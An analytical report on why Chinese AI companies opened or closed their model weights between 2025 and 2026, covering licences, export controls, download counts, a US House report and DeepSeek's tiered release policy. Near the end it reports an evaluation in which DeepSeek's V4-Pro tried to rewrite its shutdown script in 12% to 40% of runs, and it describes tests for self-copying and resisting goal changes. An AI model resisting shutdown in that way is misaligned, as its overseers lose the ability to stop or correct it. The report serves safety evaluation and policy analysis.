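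Moonshot also found a way to earn money from those hosts. K3's weights are open, but its licence now requires a company that sells the model as a service and has more than $20 million in annual sales to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, which can take up to 30% of the revenue. A host that gives up 30% must charge 43% more to keep the same amount, so the fee makes it harder to undercut Moonshot's own API. DeepSeek's MIT licence has no such clause, and Liang relies instead on DeepSeek's models being cheaper to run.

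It is less certain whether Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which it released on 24 October 2026 and promoted for 3D design. A comparison that Alibaba made in November is indirect evidence that it did. Alibaba compared how well the pretrained version of its newest model and several other models, including K3.1 Pro, predict text. This test uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each token, which researchers usually get by running the weights themselves. Some APIs also supply these probabilities, so the comparison doesn't prove that the weights were published.

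### Alibaba opens its best model, then closes the next one

While Moonshot was publishing its best models, Alibaba was keeping more of its own closed. Qwen3.5-Omni, Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Max were available only through Alibaba's cloud. According to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, Alibaba had kept the weights of its top models closed since late 2025.

ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* offers a simple explanation: the teams building these models "need to make money". Recode China AI describes similar pressure inside Alibaba. The Qwen team could once measure success by downloads and others' variants of its models, but as Qwen became more important, Alibaba wanted it to help sell cloud services and consumer apps. Both are outside interpretations, though they fit what Alibaba released.

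Moonshot's K3 seems to have interrupted this trend. Within days of K3's launch, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max and promised to publish the weights. It released the model on 3 August 2026 with 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active, and said the weights would follow the next week (Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*). Alibaba had published them by mid-August. In the accompanying description, Qwen wrote that this was its first open release of a Max-class model.

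*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* calls this a "strategic shift", and notes that while Alibaba had kept its best models to itself, Moonshot and Z.ai had taken turns leading among open models. Artificial Analysis scored Qwen3.8-Max at 58 and K3 at 60. Alibaba never said it was responding to Moonshot, but the timing and the break with its usual practice make this likely. DeepSeek influenced the decision at most indirectly, through Moonshot, which had started publishing models after R1.

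Alibaba kept some features of Qwen3.8-Max for paying customers. The published version handles only text and always reasons before it answers, whereas the paid version also accepts images and video, can answer without reasoning and comes with built-in tools. Qwen recommends its API to users who do not want to run the model themselves. Few could run it easily, because the weights alone take up 2.4 terabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. Liang told investors that DeepSeek publishes the same model it runs for its customers, so even at this point Alibaba was less open than DeepSeek.

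Its licence requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to credit Qwen, the same thresholds as in Moonshot's K2 licence. A company that sells the model as a service, or builds a coding assistant on it, needs a separate licence once its revenue passes $50 million a year. Alibaba can now charge large competitors that host its model, which partly fixes the weakness in its cloud strategy. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B came out under Apache 2.0 with all its features.

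Three months later, Alibaba returned to closed weights for its flagship. It launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026, again with 2.4 trillion parameters but with only 71 billion active. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts it with the supposedly open weights of "earlier Qwen flagships". Alibaba did release the weights of Qwen3 in April 2025 and of a reduced form of Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026. But Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max were closed, so Qwen3.8-Max was the exception in the Max line.

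Alibaba gave no reason for the decision when it launched the model. Its announcement did not mention publishing the weights of Qwen4-Max, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (박, 2026). Alibaba had no obvious lead to protect. The model came first on four of the 16 tests that Alibaba published, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot led on the other 12.

But it was much cheaper to use. On Alibaba's own test of office work, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67. Much of the saving comes from the model needing fewer tokens and fewer active parameters, so a competitor hosting the weights would get it too. Liang's argument for publishing depends on the developer being able to run its model more cheaply than anyone else, and that advantage has to come from something outside the weights.

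Qwen4-Max may also draw on DeepSeek's work. One of its new components looks up short sequences of tokens in a large table, which adds capacity with little extra computation. 박 notes that this resembles DeepSeek's published Engram method. But Alibaba neither cited that work nor published the detailed formulas, so outsiders cannot tell whether it used the same method. If it did, Alibaba benefited from DeepSeek's openness, as Moonshot had, but did not share the result.

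The closest thing to an explanation came on an earnings call three days after the launch. Asked whether models or applications would matter more in future, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that an app without a distinctive and stronger model might struggle to keep its users, and that apps built on the same model are easy to replace (每经网, 2026). He was not talking about the weights of Qwen4-Max. But Alibaba now has a consumer chatbot and an office assistant that depend on its models, and if Wu is right, publishing the best one would help competing apps catch up.

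Alibaba still plans to publish small and medium-sized Qwen4 models, according to 凤凰网's *阿里发布Qwen4-Max* (2026). That would return it to its 2025 practice of giving away most of the Qwen family and selling access to the largest model.

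## Other causes of the shift, and how far it went

### Who was publishing before R1

Baidu and Moonshot changed their policies after R1, but other Chinese developers had published weights earlier. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released GLM-130B with Tsinghua University in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. Tencent published the 389-billion-parameter language model Hunyuan-Large in November 2024. The start-up MiniMax released the weights of its MiniMax-01 models in mid-January 2025, days before R1, so R1 cannot have influenced that release, though DeepSeek's earlier models may have.

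R1 seems to have affected which models these companies published. Zhipu (Z.ai) kept its 2024 flagship, GLM-4, closed and released only a much smaller version, but in July 2025 it published the weights of its new flagship, GLM-4.5. Hugging Face says that Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax adjusted within months of R1, and that Z.ai and MiniMax released their most advanced open models so far at the end of 2025.

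Tencent was among the first large companies to put DeepSeek's model into its consumer products. Hugging Face describes this as a move "from borrowing to building", in which Tencent tested other companies' models at scale and only later released its own. But Tencent's own Hunyuan-Large came out before R1, which doesn't fit that order. Tencent did publish more from May 2025, mainly in vision, video and 3D, where it was already strong.

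DeepSeek's example influenced most of the industry, but ByteDance changed least. In 2025 it published a model that operates software by looking at the screen, a programming model called Seed-Coder and, in August, a general language model with 36 billion parameters. It kept the main models behind Doubao, the largest chatbot, closed. Doubao passed 100 million daily users that December. In late 2026 ByteDance was still selling access to its best models, as was Alibaba with Qwen4-Max.

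### Chip controls

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training language models and the equipment to make them. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief by DigiChina and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes these controls and the launch of ChatGPT the following month as a double shock to Chinese developers.

AI companies need chips to run models for users as well as to train them. A developer short of chips can publish its weights so that other companies can run the model for some users. Moonshot was short of capacity when it published K3, but it had released K2's weights a year earlier, so that shortage probably wasn't what first led it to open weights.

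A chip shortage also rewards engineers who can get more out of each chip. *DeepSeek引发的AI创新和开源生态发展的思考* (武, 2025), by a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, divides DeepSeek's approach into three steps: making up for weak hardware with better software, spreading the result through open source, and putting the ecosystem first. The export controls directly explain the first step but explain the second less well. Publishing a design saves computing power for companies that copy it, as Moonshot did with K2, but not for the publisher, which has already run the experiments.

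The timing also weakens this explanation, because Baidu and Moonshot kept their flagship models closed for the more than two years between the start of the controls and R1's release. ByteDance faces the same controls and still keeps its flagship closed. Scarce computing power can even be a reason to keep a model closed and charge more for it. The controls help explain why Chinese models became cheap to run, but explain much less about why companies released the weights.

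### Customers abroad

Using a Chinese developer's API usually means sending data to that developer, which many foreign companies are unwilling to do and some governments object to. Italy's data protection authority acted to block DeepSeek's app ten days after R1's release. The order did not affect anyone running the downloaded weights on a computer in Italy.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls. Even the congressional committees that investigated Airbnb accept that running the model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

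Open weights won Alibaba a prominent foreign user in Airbnb, but Airbnb has paid Alibaba nothing for this use and has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer. The wish to sell abroad is also a plausible motive for 01.AI, which sells much of its software abroad, but it explains little about Baidu, whose search engine, chatbot and cloud mainly serve Chinese users.

### Meta's example

Meta gave researchers its Llama model in February 2023 and allowed commercial use of Llama 2 that July. Chinese companies used both the weights and the design heavily. 01.AI's Yi-34B had essentially the same architecture as Llama, and Liang said in his July 2024 interview that borrowing the architecture was reasonable for a company that wanted to release applications quickly. Llama 2's licence also set a size threshold before Moonshot's and Alibaba's did, requiring companies with more than 700 million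 monthly users to negotiate with Meta.

Llama probably did more than DeepSeek to bring about the first wave of Chinese open models, which includes Yi and the early Qwen releases of 2023. Some companies still kept their models closed, and Robin Li argued against open models throughout 2024, when Llama was the best-known example. R1 differed from Llama in ways that mattered to someone in Li's position. It came close to OpenAI's best released model, and a Chinese competitor had made it under the chip controls his own company faced.

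Chinese models soon overtook Llama as a starting point for other developers. By mid-2025, according to Hugging Face, developers had built more than 113,000 models on Qwen and 27,000 on Llama.

### State support

The Chinese government published a national plan for AI in 2017 and has since organised the construction of eight computing hubs and ten data-centre clusters. In August 2025 it released the "AI+" plan to spread the use of AI throughout the economy. Free models that a factory or hospital can adapt and run on its own premises suit that aim. Hugging Face calls R1 the "catalyst" that put the existing computing infrastructure to use.

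China's leaders also publicly showed their approval of DeepSeek. On the day R1 came out, Liang attended a meeting chaired by the premier, Li Qiang. On 17 February 2025 he was among the business leaders who met President Xi Jinping. Other executives almost certainly noticed, but Baidu had announced its policy change three days before the meeting with Xi.

Officials seem to have been reacting to DeepSeek as well. A policy brief of 1 April 2025 on a Commerce Ministry server, *开源大模型DeepSeek 实现三个“首次”*, calls DeepSeek a new model for open-source AI worldwide and urges China to move faster to take advantage of the trend. By then Baidu had promised to release Ernie 4.5, and the AI+ plan came out after Baidu had done so and Moonshot had published K2. This order of events fits Stanford HAI's view that state support was substantial but not the only cause. The government backed a change that companies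 had already begun, and its support made it safer for them to continue.

Rumours circulated in July 2026 of a government order requiring companies to publish their weights. They remain unconfirmed, and Alibaba could hardly have launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model four months later if such an order existed.

### What the download figures measure

Hugging Face attributes 41% of its downloads over a year to Chinese models. Over six months it counted more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's.

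Three billion downloads in six months is more than 16 million a day, far too many for each to represent a person choosing a model. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, so a program that fetches a model every time a server starts can add thousands of downloads without adding any users. The count can also understate use, because a company may download a model once and serve millions of people from its own copy. Small models are downloaded more than large ones because they run on ordinary computers, and Alibaba publishes many of them.

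The figures exclude use through apps and APIs, so they miss most of the activity that earns DeepSeek and Moonshot money, and all use of closed models such as those behind Doubao. They are good evidence that Qwen has become a standard component for developers, but not that people use Qwen seven times as much as Google's AI.

The number of models built on Qwen is a somewhat better guide, because someone had to make each one. But many of them are only compressed copies or experiments that nobody else uses.

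### The House report on American companies

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a joint report on their investigation into how a few American companies use Chinese models. The companies included Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that these companies used the models for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory.

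DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had used 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost it at least $5,000 each to run. Like Airbnb, it had paid the developers nothing. IANS points out that spending figures can therefore reveal little about how widely American companies use Chinese models. The evidence from these three companies shows that some large businesses rely on the models for everyday work, though three companies are too few to show how common this is.

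The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes this adoption to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to that of the best models. It also finds that American developers offer no competitive open alternative at a similar price. These ordinary commercial reasons match what the companies said.

The committee compares the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which then took years and billions of dollars to remove. The comparison is only partly apt, because a carrier with Huawei equipment depends on the supplier for parts and updates, whereas a downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer does. Replacing a model can still be slow, and DoorDash estimated that it would take six months for one embedded in a larger system. The committee also warns that Chinese models may behave differently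 in ways that ordinary tests do not detect, and having a copy of the weights does not remove that risk.

The report announced in House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) concludes that China distributes open weights as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and that "the monetization phase has begun". Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed, four days before the report came out, fits that conclusion but does not confirm it, because a company under pressure to earn money would do the same without any state strategy. The events of 2025 are evidence against a single plan, since Baidu, Moonshot and Alibaba turned to open weights at different times and ByteDance mostly did not.

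The committee also says that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. Such distillation could help explain how Chinese companies caught up so cheaply. It does not explain why they released their models' weights, because a company can distil a competitor's model and keep its own closed.

### Pressure for revenue, and Tang Jie's doubts

Z.ai and MiniMax announced plans to go public soon after their model releases at the end of 2025. Listed companies have to report revenue to shareholders, who may be less patient than DeepSeek's founder, who also owns a hedge fund. Moonshot also plans to list, and already charges large hosts of its K3 model. Stanford HAI considers the business models behind Chinese open weights unproven.

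In January 2026, the month Z.ai listed in Hong Kong, its co-founder Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, told a conference in Beijing that Chinese open releases had led some people to think China had overtaken the United States, when the gap might be widening. He said American companies keep most of their large models closed, so leading among open models is little evidence that China is ahead overall.

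Six months later, K3 placed high in a ranking that included closed models, which partly addressed Tang's doubt. But a public ranking can cover only models that outsiders can use. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, and his doubt still applies to those.

### DeepSeek's release policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing severe risks from its models. The summary restates DeepSeek's commitment to open weights and, for the first time, sets out when the company would withhold them. The Chinese news site Guancha, working from copies others had saved, reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that DeepSeek had removed the document from its website by the next day. Guancha gave no reason for the removal, so it is uncertain whether the policy still stands in this form.

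Under the policy, DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model through its website and API and whether to publish the weights. A model may be approved for the website and API but not for the release of its weights, so the policy would allow exceptions to the practice Liang had described to investors in May.

A developer can correct mistakes in a model it hosts, but not in copies that others have downloaded. When DeepSeek runs a model itself, it can filter requests and answers, block an abusive user, replace the model or switch it off. Weights are files, and anyone who downloads them can copy them, share them and train the model to stop refusing requests. If DeepSeek later finds a danger, it can delete its own copy and publish a safer version, but it cannot change or delete the copies on other people's machines. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the weights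 also come without DeepSeek's filters.

DeepSeek commissioned the safety organisation Concordia AI to evaluate its V4-Pro model, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. In one test, the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 12% of the time with DeepSeek's filters in place and 40% of the time without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

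DeepSeek therefore tests any model it plans to publish with its filters off. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes a model copying itself or resisting changes to its goals. In each area, testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. They then place the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with other companies' models. The Beijing News' *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026) reports that DeepSeek compares models area by area and ignores the overall ranking, because a model that is mediocre in general may still be unusually good at something like breaking into computers.

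| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading models offered through controlled access | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers releasing in stages |
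| L3 | At least equal to those leading models | As for L2, plus analysis showing a documented safety margin |

The further analysis checks a model against "red lines", levels of danger it must not reach. DeepSeek takes these red lines from a framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhidongxi's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) adds that, for L2 models, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after release. That favours, for example, removing dangerous material from the training data over adding a filter later.

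The first tier reasonably assumes that publishing a model adds little danger if people can already download a stronger one. But the standard rises whenever a company publishes a more capable model. If Moonshot released a model that was better at cyberattacks, DeepSeek's next one could fall from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. A flagship meant to lead the open models would probably reach L2 or L3 in at least one area, so the restrictions apply mainly to the kind of release that made DeepSeek influential.

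How strict they are depends on people inside the company. The ethics committee has at least seven members, from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Outside experts join only when the committee invites them. DeepSeek promises to keep the teams that evaluate models independent of those that manage releases. But according to ChinaTechNews, it relies on expert judgement, sets no numerical limits, and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for the most capable models. If DeepSeek held back a model, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it did so because the model was dangerous or because it was valuable.

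Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent also recently announced measures to weaken their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, so that publishing the weights is less risky.
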